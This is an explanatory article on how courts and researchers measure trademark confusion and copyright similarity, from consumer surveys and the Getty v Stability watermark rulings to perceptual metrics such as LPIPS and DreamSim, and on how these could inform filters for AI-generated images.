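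Surveys seem to carry weight when judges accept them. Bartholomew and colleagues cite a review of court opinions in which 91.7% of those that credited a survey also favored the side that had presented it. This doesn't show that the surveys decided the cases, because judges may be more willing to credit a survey that agrees with a conclusion they reached on other grounds. The same review found that litigants use surveys less often than lawyers tend to assume.

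For the striped shoe, a court that wanted 15% net confusion could reasonably find the estimate of 20% sufficient, but it could also note that the lower end of the interval, 12%, is below that threshold. Although courts have avoided choosing a fixed number, an operator has to set the share *h* at which an output counts as harmful. Anything between about 10% and 25% would have some support in American practice.

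### Guesses that count as beliefs

Even a well-designed survey usually treats a confident answer and a guess alike. *Consumer Uncertainty in Trademark Law* (Beebe, Germano and colleagues, 2023) argues that this is a basic fault in all the leading formats. Respondents can normally answer "don't know", but decades of surveys show that very few do. Surveys count the rest as confused or not confused, however sure they are.

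In a series of experiments, Beebe and colleagues altered the standard questions to recover the missing information. They began with the Teflon format, which tests whether people take a word for a brand name or for the ordinary name of a kind of product. In one version, they asked the usual question and then followed up on the answer. In others, respondents placed their view on a seven-point or continuous scale. They tried the follow-up question and the seven-point scale on Squirt surveys and added a measure of uncertainty to the Eveready format. The changes were cheap and easy to administer, and they revealed a great deal of uncertainty that the conventional versions had not captured.

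The effect on the shoe survey could be large. Suppose that of the 64 people in the test group who named the sportswear company, 26 were fairly sure and 38 were guessing. In the control group, 4 of the 24 were fairly sure and 20 were guessing. Net confusion is still 20%, but only 11 points of it come from people who were fairly sure:

| | Test group (200) | Control group (200) | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
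| Named the company, fairly sure | 26 (13%) | 4 (2%) | 11% |
| Named the company, guessing | 38 (19%) | 20 (10%) | 9% |
| All who named the company | 64 (32%) | 24 (12%) | 20% |

The difference matters because people are more likely to act on a belief they hold strongly. Someone who is sure that a trusted company made the shoe may buy it for that reason, while someone with a vague suspicion may check the label first. Beebe and colleagues conclude that a survey showing only weakly held beliefs should not be enough on its own to prove a claim. They also suggest that such a survey could justify a milder remedy than a complete ban on the product.

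That conclusion seems right for expensive goods, which people have reason to check. It is less convincing for a candy bar, or for a picture in an advertisement that people glance at for two seconds, because they may never correct even a weak impression. An operator who collects survey labels for a filter should at least record how sure people are, which requires only one more question. The filter could then treat a picture differently if it firmly misleads 20% of people than if it only makes 20% of them wonder.

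### Measuring similarity in the brain

Another way to avoid the problems of question wording is to ask no questions about the products. Bartholomew and colleagues describe an experiment that used functional magnetic resonance imaging to record people's brain activity while they looked at products. This method detects changes in blood oxygen that accompany activity in particular parts of the brain.

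The experiment relied on repetition suppression. When a person sees the same object twice in quick succession, the parts of the brain that process objects respond less strongly the second time. If the second object is only similar to the first, the response should fall by less, so the size of the drop can measure how alike the two objects look to that person.

The researchers used two products, Reese's Peanut Butter Cups and OxiClean laundry detergent. They chose Reese's because its maker had sued over imports of a British candy called Toffee Crisp. For each product they assembled real and invented competitors that varied in how similar to it people in earlier tests had judged them to be. These included a very close relative of each product, such as Reese's Sticks.

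Inside the scanner, participants saw a rapid series of pictures showing products from three angles. A competing product often appeared just before the Reese's or OxiClean package. In some pairs the original appeared twice, so the researchers could measure the brain response to two identical products. They did not tell participants what the study was about. Participants were asked to press a button whenever a picture appeared upside down, which kept them looking at the products without making them think about brands.

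The team then compared the index with questionnaires about the same products. They had worded some to favor the plaintiff and others to favor the defendant, and the index agreed best with a neutrally worded version. The index could therefore help when the two sides in a trademark case present surveys with very different results, which happens often.

The index measures similarity, not confusion, as Bartholomew and colleagues acknowledge. They say no brain-based test can currently detect confusion, which may involve memory, reasoning and emotion as well as sight. Someone could see that two candy wrappers are nearly identical and still know that different companies made them. People can also be confused when there is little similarity, as when a small logo on an otherwise unfamiliar shoe leads them to attribute it to the wrong maker.

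Lying in a scanner also resembles shopping even less than answering a survey does. But the experiment provides evidence that people's sense of visual similarity is consistent enough to measure on a continuous scale, and that questionnaires can distort it.

### What no measure of perception includes

Better measurements of what consumers think would not settle every trademark question, and Bartholomew, a law professor, has since argued that courts risk relying on them too much. The usual justification for trademark law is that reliable marks save consumers the trouble of investigating who made each product. The law also protects competition and free expression. An accurate reading of consumers' minds would give a court nearly all it needed for the first purpose, but no survey or brain scan can show how much weight the other two should have.

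His example for competition is the Supreme Court's 2020 decision on the name Booking.com. The company had presented a survey in which 74.8% of respondents thought the name was a brand, and the Court ruled 8–1 that whether the name was generic depended on how consumers perceived it. Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, worried that the company could now keep competitors from using ordinary language. A company with enough money can use advertising to create the associations that a survey later measures.

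The same could happen with stripes. Suppose a sportswear company spends years teaching the public to connect slanted stripes with its shoes, and net confusion over any shoe with such stripes rises from 8% to 20%. A filter that correctly predicted the rise would start blocking these shoes for every small designer who used the service, even though the designs hadn't changed.

Bartholomew points to the *Rogers* test, which American courts developed for artistic works, as a protection for free expression. It lets a judge dismiss a claim without investigating confusion if the use of a mark has some artistic relevance and does not explicitly mislead people. In the Bad Spaniels case, the Supreme Court held that this protection does not apply when a company uses the imitation as its own trademark. Bartholomew sees that decision as another step toward making consumer perception the main question.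 He wants courts to weigh other considerations as well as evidence of perception.

A filter can separate the estimate of confusion from policy choices more easily than a court can. The estimate of how many people would be confused should be as accurate as possible. The operator can then set a higher limit *h* for common design features that competitors need, or make an exception for parody, and explain that choice as policy. If the operator instead lowers the estimate for sympathetic cases, nobody will be able to tell whether the filter misjudged how many people would be confused or was lenient on purpose.

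### A generated picture has no shop around it

A shoe's price, its box and the name of the shop help a buyer work out who made it, but a newly generated picture has none of these. In the watermark case, Smith therefore had to decide what counts as context when a user generates a picture that carries a mark.

Getty argued that the court should look only at what was on the screen when the watermark appeared. Stability wanted to include what users had read before they reached the model, such as its documentation and terms of service. Smith agreed with Stability that a court should consider all the circumstances likely to affect the consumer's mind, including earlier ones. She accepted that a person who downloads the model will probably have read its documentation and will know that it makes synthetic pictures. But this knowledge did not rule out confusion, because people who know that a picture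 is synthetic can still believe that the model's developer had a license from Getty.

She also rejected Getty's suggestion that some users would pay little attention to the pictures. In her view, people who prompt a model for a particular picture will look at the result with at least moderate care, and some will look very carefully. Confusion is more serious for a developer if it persists even when users look carefully.

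Before considering confusion, Smith had to decide whether each version of Stable Diffusion had produced a watermark for at least one real user in the United Kingdom. She disregarded some of the pictures Getty had made for the trial because their prompts were contrived. The evidence from real use included an August 2022 Reddit discussion in which a user said that asking for "vector art" had put the watermark of iStock, Getty's stock-photo site, all over the pictures. The technology site The Verge published another picture, which came from a prompt containing "news photo". Stability conceded that the early versions produced watermarks to a "non-trivial" extent.

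For version 2, Stability relied on experiments with 1,000 and 525 prompts, which produced no watermarks apart from two very distorted ones on a single picture. Smith was not persuaded, and simple statistics support her, because experiments of this size can rule out only a common problem. If 1,000 randomly chosen prompts yield no clear watermark, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. On a service that had made 170 million pictures, as Stability's web service had by October 2022, that rate would mean about 500,000 pictures with clear watermarks.

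The findings differed by version and by mark:

| Version of Stable Diffusion | iStock watermark | Getty Images watermark |
|---|---|---|
| 1.x, through Stability's own services | Infringement, both as an identical mark and through likely confusion | Real users saw it, but no infringement found |
| 2.x | No evidence that real users saw it | Infringement by version 2.1, through likely confusion |
| XL and 1.6 | No evidence that real users saw it | No evidence that real users saw it |

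Under a separate rule in English law, using an identical mark on identical goods or services is infringement even without a finding of likely confusion. Only the iStock watermark met that stricter test. Getty had made no specific argument about confusion over the version 1 pictures bearing the Getty watermark, and Smith refused to let it add one after it had seen the draft judgment. The lack of a finding of confusion for those pictures therefore does not mean that she thought the watermark harmless.

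Smith's findings of likely confusion rest on three pictures, which show spaceships, a Japanese temple garden and the so-called "Dreaming Image". Nobody could say which version of the model had made the third. The watermarks on the pictures were highly similar to Getty's real marks, which are very distinctive, and Stability supplied the same or nearly the same kind of service as Getty. Smith reasoned that many users would not expect a large corporation to let others use its marks without permission, so a license would seem the natural explanation. She warned that other watermarks on other pictures might lead to a different result. Law360's *Getty Gets Pyrrhic Victory In UK Stability AI Case* quotes the judge as calling her findings "both historic and extremely limited in scope".

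According to CMS's case summary, *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, Smith rejected Getty's other trademark claims, which were that the watermarks had damaged or exploited the reputation of its marks. Smith did not decide the related claim of passing off, which concerns misrepresentation to customers.

### What has happened on appeal

In the High Court of Justice's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), a short ruling of December 16, Smith refused Stability permission to appeal against the trademark findings. Stability had argued that people who see a watermark understand it as a device for making a picture unusable, not as a sign of who supplied it. Smith replied that nobody had presented evidence for this at trial, and that a consumer could respond to both purposes at once. Stability could still ask the Court of Appeal directly for permission, as IPKat's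 *Permission to appeal granted in Getty Images v Stability copyright claim* explains.

The appeal that did go ahead is about copyright. Smith gave Getty permission to challenge her decision that the model itself is not an "infringing copy" of Getty's photographs, a question no court had considered before. According to Popple and Acton (2026), the appeal concerns that claim, which is about importing and distributing the model in the United Kingdom. Getty was due to put its case to the Court of Appeal in 2026 (Pinsent Masons, *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*). The court's decision about the model will not change Smith's findings about how people see a watermark. Stability has retired all the versions concerned.

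### What a survey of generated pictures would have to ask

Smith cited no consumer survey in finding confusion. The only evidence Smith mentioned from a real user was an October 2022 message to Getty from a person in the United States who kept getting iStock watermarks. The user asked whether the pictures were legal to use and how Stable Diffusion licensed material from Getty. Smith read this as support for the view that people would assume a license. Stability later argued that the message could mean other things, which is a fair point about any single message.

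A survey could have tested the assumption, but the standard Eveready question would have been a poor test. It asks who put out the picture, and a person who sees "Getty Images" stamped on it can answer "Getty Images" just by reading the words. Also, most of the confusion Smith found among skilled users was about permission, which the question does not cover. A better survey would show the picture in the service's own interface and ask who, if anyone, supplied it. It would then ask whether the developer did or did not have permission from any other company, and let respondents say they had no opinion.

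The control group could see the same picture with the watermark of an invented photo agency, because some people may assume that AI companies license all the pictures they train on. If 40% of the test group believed that Stability had a license from Getty and 30% of the control group believed it had one from the invented agency, the real watermark would account for only 10 percentage points.

The striped shoe raises a different difficulty because the shoe in the picture does not exist. The person who typed the prompt knows that no company made it, so it would be strange to ask them "Who makes this shoe?" The question makes sense for shoppers once an advertiser has used the picture to sell something. English law recognizes this kind of confusion among people who come across goods after the sale.

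The surveyor would therefore have to put the shoe into a plausible advertisement and show it to people who buy running shoes. If the advertisement carried another company's name in large letters, net confusion might fall from 20% to 5%, but if it showed only the shoe and a price, net confusion might stay at 20%. A filter has to run before the advertisement exists. The operator can label training pictures under one standard setting, such as an advertisement with no brand name, but the filter's estimates will be too high for users who add their own branding and may be wrong in either direction for other uses.

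Surveys are also far too slow to use on each output. With 200 people in each of two groups, testing 1,000 pictures would take 400,000 answers. A developer could instead survey a varied sample of pictures and use the results to train or check a faster method, such as a similarity score, a vision-language model that applies the legal factors, or a language model that simulates survey respondents. The sample would have to include many pictures that confuse almost nobody, since most of the pictures the filter checks will be of that kind.

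## Substantial similarity and the ordinary observer

Copyright infringement depends on how much of an author's expression the copier took. Expression is the particular form an author gives to an idea, in words, lines or sounds. Copyright protects that form but not the idea, which anyone may use. Unlike trademark confusion, infringement doesn't require anyone to be mistaken. A publisher who printed someone else's novel with "unauthorized copy" on the cover would infringe even though no reader would be fooled.

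In an American copyright case, the owner has to prove both that the defendant copied the work and that the two works are substantially similar. Two photographers who independently take nearly the same picture therefore do not infringe each other's copyright. Independent creation is not a defense to trademark infringement.

### Three tests applied to one pair of pictures

Suppose a little-known photographer balances an empty white running shoe on its toe on a red track, as if an invisible runner were pushing off. The photographer shoots from the ground, with the untied laces streaming out behind the shoe and a low sun casting its shadow across three lanes. Years later, a user types "a running shoe on a track". The model returns a blue shoe in a different stadium, but with the same tilt, streaming laces and long shadow.

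The ordinary observer test comes from a 1946 case in which the songwriter Ira Arnstein accused Cole Porter of taking his tunes. Its author was Judge Jerome Frank, who two years later was asking teenagers about girdles. Balganesh, Manta and Wilkinson-Ryan (2014), in *Judging Similarity*, describe two steps:

1. The jury decides whether the defendant copied, from evidence of access to the work and from the similarities. Experts may testify and take the works apart.
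2. The jury decides whether the copying went too far, from the reaction of an ordinary observer. Experts may not help. In Arnstein's case this meant how much Porter had taken of "what is pleasing to the ears of lay listeners".

For the shoes, an expert could testify at step 1 that two people would be unlikely to choose that tilt and those laces independently. The photographer could also try to show that her picture was in the model's training data. At step 2, the jurors would look at both pictures, and nobody would tell them that a low sun is a common device. Many would probably find that the picture of the blue shoe copies too much of hers.

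According to GW Law's *Complaining Works*, Judge Clark argued in dissent that Frank had assigned the experts to the wrong step. His objection still has force, because ordinary people can often see that one picture copies another but may need an expert to tell them which of the shared features copyright protects.

California's film studios litigate under a different test, which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, introduced in 1977. Three of its judges restated the test in the Ninth Circuit's *Sedlik v. Von Drachenberg* (2026):

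1. The extrinsic part covers objective similarities. The court removes whatever copyright does not protect and compares the rest, often with help from experts. A judge can sometimes decide this part before trial.
2. The intrinsic part covers the impression the works make as a whole. The jury decides, without experts, whether an ordinary reasonable observer would find their expression similar.

The owner must win both parts. An expert for the photographer might persuade the judge that the tilt, the laces and the camera height are protected choices. But if the jurors found the white shoe eerie and the blue one cheerful, they could still decide that the pictures differ in overall feel, and the photographer would lose.

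In 1989 Jeffrey Sedlik photographed the jazz musician Miles Davis with a finger to his lips, having arranged Davis's fingers to suggest a series of musical notes. In 2017 the tattoo artist Katherine Von Drachenberg, known as Kat Von D, traced the photograph to make a stencil and tattooed the portrait on a friend. Sedlik sued, but the jurors examined the tattoo on the friend's arm and found that it was not substantially similar to the photograph. Three appeals judges upheld the verdict in January 2026. Because the jury had found no intrinsic similarity, the judges did not consider the extrinsic part of the test.

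Two of the three judges disliked the rule they had applied. Judge Kim Wardlaw suggested abandoning the intrinsic part, and Judge Anthony Johnstone thought that it had lost its legal content and left juries free to ignore copyright law. Law360's *9th Circ. Grants Rare Rehearing In Kat Von D Tattoo Fight* reports that in June 2026 the court agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel and vacated the January ruling. Sedlik's lawyers have since asked that panel to end the intrinsic test (Law360's *En Banc 9th Circ. Mulls Copyright Test Change In Tattoo Case*), but it does not appear to have ruled yet. The IP Policy Institute's *Oct. 6 Panel on Sedlik* (2026) mentions the complaint that the two-part test puts copyright owners at a disadvantage, because a defendant can win early on the extrinsic part alone, while an owner nearly always needs a jury.

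Abstraction-filtration-comparison is a third test, which another appeals court devised in 1992 for computer programs. Scheffler, Tromer and Varia (2022), in *Formalizing Human Ingenuity*, report that the Tenth Circuit uses it for all copyright cases and the Sixth Circuit uses a slight variation. It has three steps:

1. Describe the original work at several levels, from its fine detail up to its general subject.
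2. At each level, remove ideas, features that practical constraints dictate, and anything in the public domain.
3. Compare what is left with the other work.

The photographer's picture might come through the second step like this:

| Feature of the photograph | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A running shoe on a track | Removed | Idea |
| An empty shoe that seems to run by itself | Removed | Idea, even if nobody had thought of it before |
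| Lanes, laces, a treaded sole | Removed | Nearly any picture of the subject has them |
| Low sun and a long shadow | Removed if taken alone | Common photographic technique |
| This tilt, this curve of the laces and this shadow, seen from this height | Kept | The photographer's own combination of choices |

The model's picture closely matches the last row, so the photographer would have a good case. If the picture had shown, from above, an empty shoe running by itself at noon with its laces tied, the two pictures would share only material that anyone may use, though viewers might still say that one strongly reminded them of the other. CopyJudge, a system built on vision-language models, automates a version of this test.

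### What has to come out before the comparison

A 1971 case about jeweled, bee-shaped pins shows why overall resemblance can mislead. Herbert Rosenthal Jewelry accused a rival of copying its pin, and the pins did look alike. But Rosenthal couldn't identify what was original in its arrangement of jewels, or describe an arrangement that would not infringe. Any jeweler who covers a small bee with stones will make roughly the same object. The court found no infringement, because protecting the pin would have meant protecting the idea of a jeweled bee. An embedding model would probably give two such pins a high similarity score.

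Even exact copying can be lawful if copyright doesn't protect the copied material. In 1991 the Supreme Court ruled that a telephone directory with 1,309 listings identical to a rival's did not infringe, because names and numbers are facts and alphabetical order is not original.

Courts can also filter out too much. Every painting consists of colors that somebody has used before, so a judge who discarded each familiar element would have nothing left to protect. Copyright can therefore cover an original selection and arrangement of unprotected parts, as in the last row of the table. The Ninth Circuit applies this idea narrowly. In January 2026, it ruled for Paramount in a dispute over the film *Top Gun: Maverick* and a magazine article about the Top Gun flying school. IP Update's *Top Gun and all that jazz* (2026) describes that ruling as a strict application of filtering.

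How courts treat material that copyright doesn't protect seems to affect who wins. The UC Irvine Law Review article *An Empirical Study of Copyright's Substantial Similarity Test* found that how much the court discussed copyright's limits was one of the key factors in which side won. It also found that plaintiffs do much better on the test's first prong than on the second, but that winning the first has little effect on the outcome.

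### Mickey Mouse changes status while the pictures stay the same

American copyright in a film from the 1920s lasts until the end of the 95th year after publication. *Steamboat Willie*, from 1928, therefore became free to use on January 1, 2024. The 1929 cartoons, in which Mickey first wore white gloves, followed on January 1, 2025, and the 1930 cartoons on January 1, 2026. The 1931 cartoons will follow on January 1, 2027.

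| A generated picture copies | December 2023 | December 2024 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mickey as he looked in 1928 | Protected | Free | Free |
| Mickey with what the 1929 cartoons added | Protected | 1929 additions protected | Free |
| Mickey with original features from the late 1930s | Protected | Later features protected | Later features protected |

Gloves alone may be too slight an addition for copyright to protect, so a court might have treated the gloved Mickey as free a year early. Either way, *Steamboat Willie* entered the US public domain on January 1, 2024, and neither an observer nor a perceptual metric could have detected that change by comparing a generated mouse with the film. A filter therefore needs a record of what is protected as well as a similarity score. Someone has to update the record every January, and it must vary by country because many countries count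 the copyright term from the author's death instead of from publication.

Disney's trademarks do not expire on this schedule. If a shirt label with the 1928 mouse led shoppers to think Disney had made the shirt, Disney could still bring a trademark claim.

### The studios' case against Midjourney

The most prominent American dispute over generated characters has not reached the question of similarity. Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in California in 2025, Warner Bros. sued later that year, and the court combined the cases. The two sides are still exchanging evidence.

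PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol under which Midjourney must copy all image* (2026) reports that on September 29, 2026, Magistrate Judge A. Joel Richlin approved an agreement on how Midjourney will hand over its training data. The company must copy all the images and videos used for its video model and for versions 4 to 8 of its image model, along with their captions, into cloud storage that the studios' lawyers and experts control. A named person must declare under penalty of perjury that Midjourney has left nothing out. The data could help the studios show that Midjourney's models had access to particular films, which bears on whether copying took place, but it won't settle whether a generated character takes too much from the original.

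*Midjourney strikes back* (Grant, 2026) reported that Midjourney was demanding details of the studios' own internal use of AI. A magistrate judge ordered the studios to produce some of this data but found Midjourney's broader requests irrelevant or privileged, according to Law360's *Midjourney Faces Discovery Limits Into Studios' AI Use*.

In July 2026 Midjourney asked the court to dismiss the claim that it contributes to infringement by its users, citing a Supreme Court decision from March that limited the liability of internet providers. The studios reply that the decision still allows claims against a company that intentionally promotes infringement (Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*). The motion was still pending in mid-October. If the court reaches the question of similarity, it will have to apply whatever test the Ninth Circuit adopts in the tattoo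 case.

At least one court outside the United States has ruled on AI-generated characters. In the 2024 Ultraman case, the Guangzhou Internet Court found that an image service's pictures reproduced the character's original expression, in whole or in part.

### A formula for how much was taken

Scheffler and colleagues, who are computer scientists, propose to measure copying by how much easier it is to make the second work with the first one at hand. Let *x* be the photographer's picture and *y* the model's. The photographer's side writes a computer program *P* that produces *y* and may use *x*. The defendant's side writes a program *R* that produces *y* without the protected parts of *x*. Each program has a cost,

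cost = length of the program in bits + log₂(number of steps it runs), with the logarithm rounded up,

and the similarity of the works is cost(*R*) − cost(*P*). Scheffler and colleagues call this the derivation similarity. It is near zero if *x* is no help in making *y*, and it is largest when *y* is an exact copy.

A very short program could find *y* by trying every possible picture, but it would run for so long that the logarithm of its running time would still make its score high.

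Both programs receive a background *b* that contains the unprotected parts of *x* and *y* and any other relevant works, and using it adds no bits to their totals. Suppose the total is 6,000 bits for *R* and 1,500 for *P*, so the similarity is 4,500 bits. If the two sides then agree that an empty shoe tilted on its toe is only an idea, they put a description of it in the background. *R* might fall to 3,000 bits and *P* to 1,400, which would reduce the measured copying by about two thirds, to 1,600 bits, even though the pictures haven't changed.

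The formula handles Mickey Mouse in the same way. Before 2024, a defendant's program had to draw the *Steamboat Willie* mouse without using the film. The film is now in the public domain, so it belongs in the background, where both programs can copy it, and the difference almost vanishes. An image embedding can't represent this change in copyright status.

An ideal version of the measure would use the shortest possible programs instead of the ones the two sides happen to find:

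*D*(*x*, *y*) = *L*(*y* | *b*) − *L*(*y* | *b*, *x*),

where *L* is the lowest cost of any program that makes *y* from the inputs after the bar. Scheffler and colleagues call this version uncomputable. That is true of the older measure it builds on, Kolmogorov complexity, which ignores running time. Once running time counts, a computer could in principle try every program up to some length for a limited time and then stop. But if the cheapest program cost 6,000 bits, the search could involve something like 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ programs, so nobody will ever complete it. Courts would have to use the version with two competing programs, and the result would then depend partly on which side hired the better programmer.

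The formula is also hard to apply to pictures. In all their examples, Scheffler and colleagues require each program to reproduce *y* exactly, and for a photograph, most of the bits would describe grain and texture that no viewer cares about. They acknowledge that the difference between the two bit counts becomes unreliable when both are very large. They also allow a looser rule, under which a program only has to produce something comparable to *y*. But for an image, someone must decide what counts as comparable, and that is close to the human judgment the formula was supposed to replace.

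The two sides must also agree on the background before they start, but in the shoe case they would probably disagree mainly about whether the tilt is an idea or the photographer's expression. Scheffler and colleagues intend courts to keep deciding such questions and say they do not want to automate the legal system.

They tested the framework by reasoning through six well-known American cases, including the bee pins and the telephone directory, and it agreed with the courts each time. But in all six, the court found no infringement in the copying they examined. A formula that always gave zero would have done equally well, so the test is little evidence that the measure can recognize real infringement.

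### Facts outside the pictures change how similar they look

The ordinary observer is supposed to compare only the two works, but by the time jurors make that comparison, they have usually heard that the defendant copied and how hard the author worked. Balganesh and colleagues ran two online experiments to test whether such facts change how similar the works seem to people.

In the first, 152 people rated the similarity of eight pairs of images from 1 to 7. The researchers told everyone to judge only the works themselves. They told half of the participants, roughly, to assume that the maker of the second image had copied the first, and the others to assume that the maker had not known about it. The average rating was 4.61 in the group told to assume copying and 4.28 in the other group, and a gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

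A third of a point is a modest effect. The reported test statistic implies that, with groups of equal size, a random person from the "copied" group gave higher ratings than a random person from the other group about 62% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. The effect varied a lot from pair to pair. Two pairs of rugs had the largest gaps (3.51 against 4.20 for one pair) and were the only pairs with a significant difference on their own. A pair based on the painting *American Gothic* showed no effect. Without the two rug pairs, the overall result was only marginally significant.

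The second experiment used one pair of photographs and a scale from 1 to 10. All the participants knew that one photograph was a copy and that a finding of substantial similarity could make the copier liable. The researchers told some participants that the original photographer had spent ten minutes setting up the shot and others that it had taken two months. American copyright law gives no credit for effort, so the setup time should not have affected their ratings.

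| | Ten minutes | Two months |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 6.71 | 7.21 |
| Rated the pair 1 to 5 | 25.9% | 17.4% |
| Rated the pair 9 or 10 | 20.1% | 28.7% |

Other participants learned either that sales of the original had fallen by more than 60% since the copy appeared or that they had not changed. The two groups' ratings did not differ, but the comparison was weak because it had only 141 participants, against 352 for the comparison about effort. The researchers had dropped the sales question after seeing early results and assigned the remaining participants to the effort comparison. Adding participants after looking at the data makes a chance finding more likely, so the effect of effort (*p* = .03) is less secure than it appears.

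Balganesh and colleagues call the results definitive evidence of bias, which seems too strong for two small online studies, one of which used a single pair of pictures. Still, the direction of the bias fits other research on how context affects judgment, including an earlier experiment on listeners in music cases. A real trial also gives jurors far more reason to sympathize with the author than one sentence in a survey does.

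### Ratings as ground truth

Even a modest shift in ratings can change the label used to train a filter. Suppose an operator counts a picture as harmful when at least 25% of people rate its similarity to a protected work 9 or 10. The photographs in the second experiment would be labeled harmful if the raters believed the original took two months, but harmless if they believed it took ten minutes. The share *s*(*x*) therefore depends on the instructions as well as the picture, and an operator who combines ratings from studies with different instructions will add errors that no filter can learn to correct.

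The simplest remedy is to tell raters nothing about how either picture was made. Most people who label AI outputs know that a machine produced them, and many may assume that it copied, so the labeling task should leave out the words "AI" and "copyright" and show the pictures in random order. These ratings would come closer to the comparison the law describes, but they might predict verdicts less well, because jurors hear about the copying and the effort. An operator who wants to predict verdicts could run the task with and without this information and measure the difference.

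Hiding the background doesn't remove the unprotected material. The participants rated how alike the images looked as a whole, and nobody asked whether the shared parts were original or whether the similarity was substantial. A control could help, much as it does in a trademark survey. The operator could commission a third picture, such as an empty shoe running by itself seen from another angle, that uses the same idea and stock elements but none of the photographer's particular choices. If 60% of raters found the model's picture very similar to the photograph and 35% said the same of the control, then 25 percentage points would come from the photographer's own choices. Someone who knows copyright law would have to decide what belongs in the control.

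## Learned perceptual metrics compared with surveys

A perceptual metric is a formula, usually learned from human ratings, that scores how alike two images or sounds are. A computer can use one to check thousands of pictures a minute, while surveys are too slow to run on every output. But a metric can't replace a survey that asks people who they think made a product, because the raters it learned from were only asked which pictures looked alike.

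### How LPIPS turns features into a distance

Pixel-by-pixel differences between two pictures are a poor guide to how alike they look. Blurring a photograph visibly damages it but changes most pixels only slightly. Few people would notice if a shoe moved a little to the left, even though many pixels would change. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018) introduced LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), which instead compares the features that neural networks extract from pictures.

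A network that has learned to classify photographs processes each picture in layers. Every layer divides the picture into a grid and computes a list of numbers for each position. Each number belongs to a channel, which responds to a particular kind of pattern, such as a slanted edge or a rough texture. LPIPS compares these lists:

*d*(*x*, *x*′) = Σₗ (1/*N*ₗ) Σₚ ‖*w*ₗ ⊙ (*y*ₗₚ − *y*′ₗₚ)‖²

Here *x* and *x*′ are the two pictures, *l* is a layer, *N*ₗ is the number of positions in its grid, and *p* is one of those positions. *y*ₗₚ lists the channel values for *x* at that position, scaled so that their squares add up to 1, and *y*′ₗₚ is the same list for *x*′. *w*ₗ lists the weight of each channel. ⊙ multiplies the matching entries of two lists, and ‖·‖² adds up the squares of a list's entries.

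A small network with one layer, two positions and two channels shows how the formula works. The first channel responds to slanted edges and has weight 1, and the second responds to smooth surfaces and has weight 0.5.

| | Position 1 | Position 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1) |
| Version A | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 1) |
| Version B | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) |

Version A differs from the original only at position 1, by (−0.2, 0.2). Multiplying by the weights gives (−0.2, 0.1), the squares add up to 0.05, and averaging over the two positions gives a distance of 0.025. Version B differs only at position 2, by (−0.6, 0.2), and the same steps give 0.185, so version A is much closer to the original by this measure.

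The weights are fitted to human choices. In each trial, a person saw a 64×64-pixel patch of a photograph and two distorted versions of it, and chose the version closer to the original. The distortions included blur, noise, compression and the typical flaws of image-processing networks. Zhang and colleagues collected about 484,000 choices, used some 300,000 for fitting and kept the rest for tests. In the simplest version of LPIPS, they left the network unchanged and fitted only the channel weights (1,152 for AlexNet, one of the networks they tried). They allowed no negative weights, because a larger difference in a feature should never make two patches count as more similar.

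The version with channel weights fitted to human choices agreed with people 69.8% of the time, compared with 63.2% for pixel subtraction. People agreed with one another 73.9% of the time. With equal weights for every channel, the same network reached 68.9%, so fitting the weights added about one percentage point. Most of the improvement over pixel subtraction came from features the network had learned while classifying photographs.

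The researchers used small patches partly so that people would not think about what the picture showed. They noted that people can compare things in several respects, and that it isn't obvious whether a red circle is more like a red square or a blue circle. A patch of the striped shoe might contain half a stripe. People's choices between such patches can be used to fit a formula for how noticeable a blur is, but they contain almost no information about brands.

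### DreamSim and the pictures people agreed on

LPIPS compares pictures position by position, so it suits two versions of one photograph better than two photographs of similar shoes. In *DreamSim*, Fu, Tamir and colleagues (2023) built a metric for the second kind of comparison. They used Stable Diffusion to generate 100,000 triplets, each with a reference picture and two alternatives made from the same prompt. The pictures in a triplet differed in things like pose, viewpoint, color and the number of objects. Raters chose which alternative was more similar to the reference.

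The researchers wanted judgments that people make automatically and share, so they kept only triplets on which everyone agreed. They collected votes in ten rounds and dropped a triplet at the first disagreement. The second round removed 18,904 triplets. At the end, 20,019 remained, with an average of seven unanimous votes each.

DreamSim concatenates the embeddings from three existing networks, CLIP, OpenCLIP and DINO, and uses 1 minus the cosine similarity as its distance. Fu and colleagues tuned less than 1% of the networks' parameters so that, in each triplet, the alternative raters had chosen would be closer to the reference than the one they had rejected. DreamSim matched the raters' choices on 96.2% of 2,120 held-out triplets, compared with 70.7% for LPIPS, 83.1% for CLIP and 90.1% for DINO.

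The 96.2% figure covers only cases on which people agree, because the researchers removed the triplets that divided their raters. When a picture confuses 20% of shoppers, people disagree about it. Disagreement about likeness is different from disagreement about who made a shoe, but the data still provide no evidence that a DreamSim distance can predict what share of people will hold a given view.

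When raters choose which of two pictures is more like a reference, their choices do not show how alike two pictures have to be before people call them similar. If the reference is a shoe and the alternatives are a teapot and a truck, raters still have to pick one. A metric fitted to such choices learns only the order of the distances, and the data would fit equally well if every distance were doubled, so an operator who wants a threshold has to get it from another source.

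DreamSim's choices changed more when the researchers replaced the foreground with random noise than when they replaced the background. This is useful for product pictures, because the shoe would probably count for more than the track. DreamSim is less suitable for real people's faces, which appear in under 0.5% of the triplets because the team avoided prompts for people that tended to produce malformed pictures. The tuning also slightly reduced agreement with people on a separate dataset about conceptual similarity, such as whether two objects belong to related categories.

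### Edited copies and shared meanings

Developers train some embeddings for comparing pictures without human ratings of similarity. *A Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection* (Pizzi, Roy and colleagues, 2022) describes SSCD, built at Meta to recognize copies of pictures that moderators had already reviewed. During training, a program makes two altered versions of each picture by cropping, blurring or recoloring it, or by adding text or emoji. The network learns to give those two versions similar embeddings and to give other pictures different ones.

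The researchers define two images as copies only if they come from the same two-dimensional source, so a second photograph of the same shoe from another angle is not a copy. SSCD is sensible for checking whether a generator has reproduced a training picture, but it would not normally flag the striped shoe, because that image is not an edit of any photograph.

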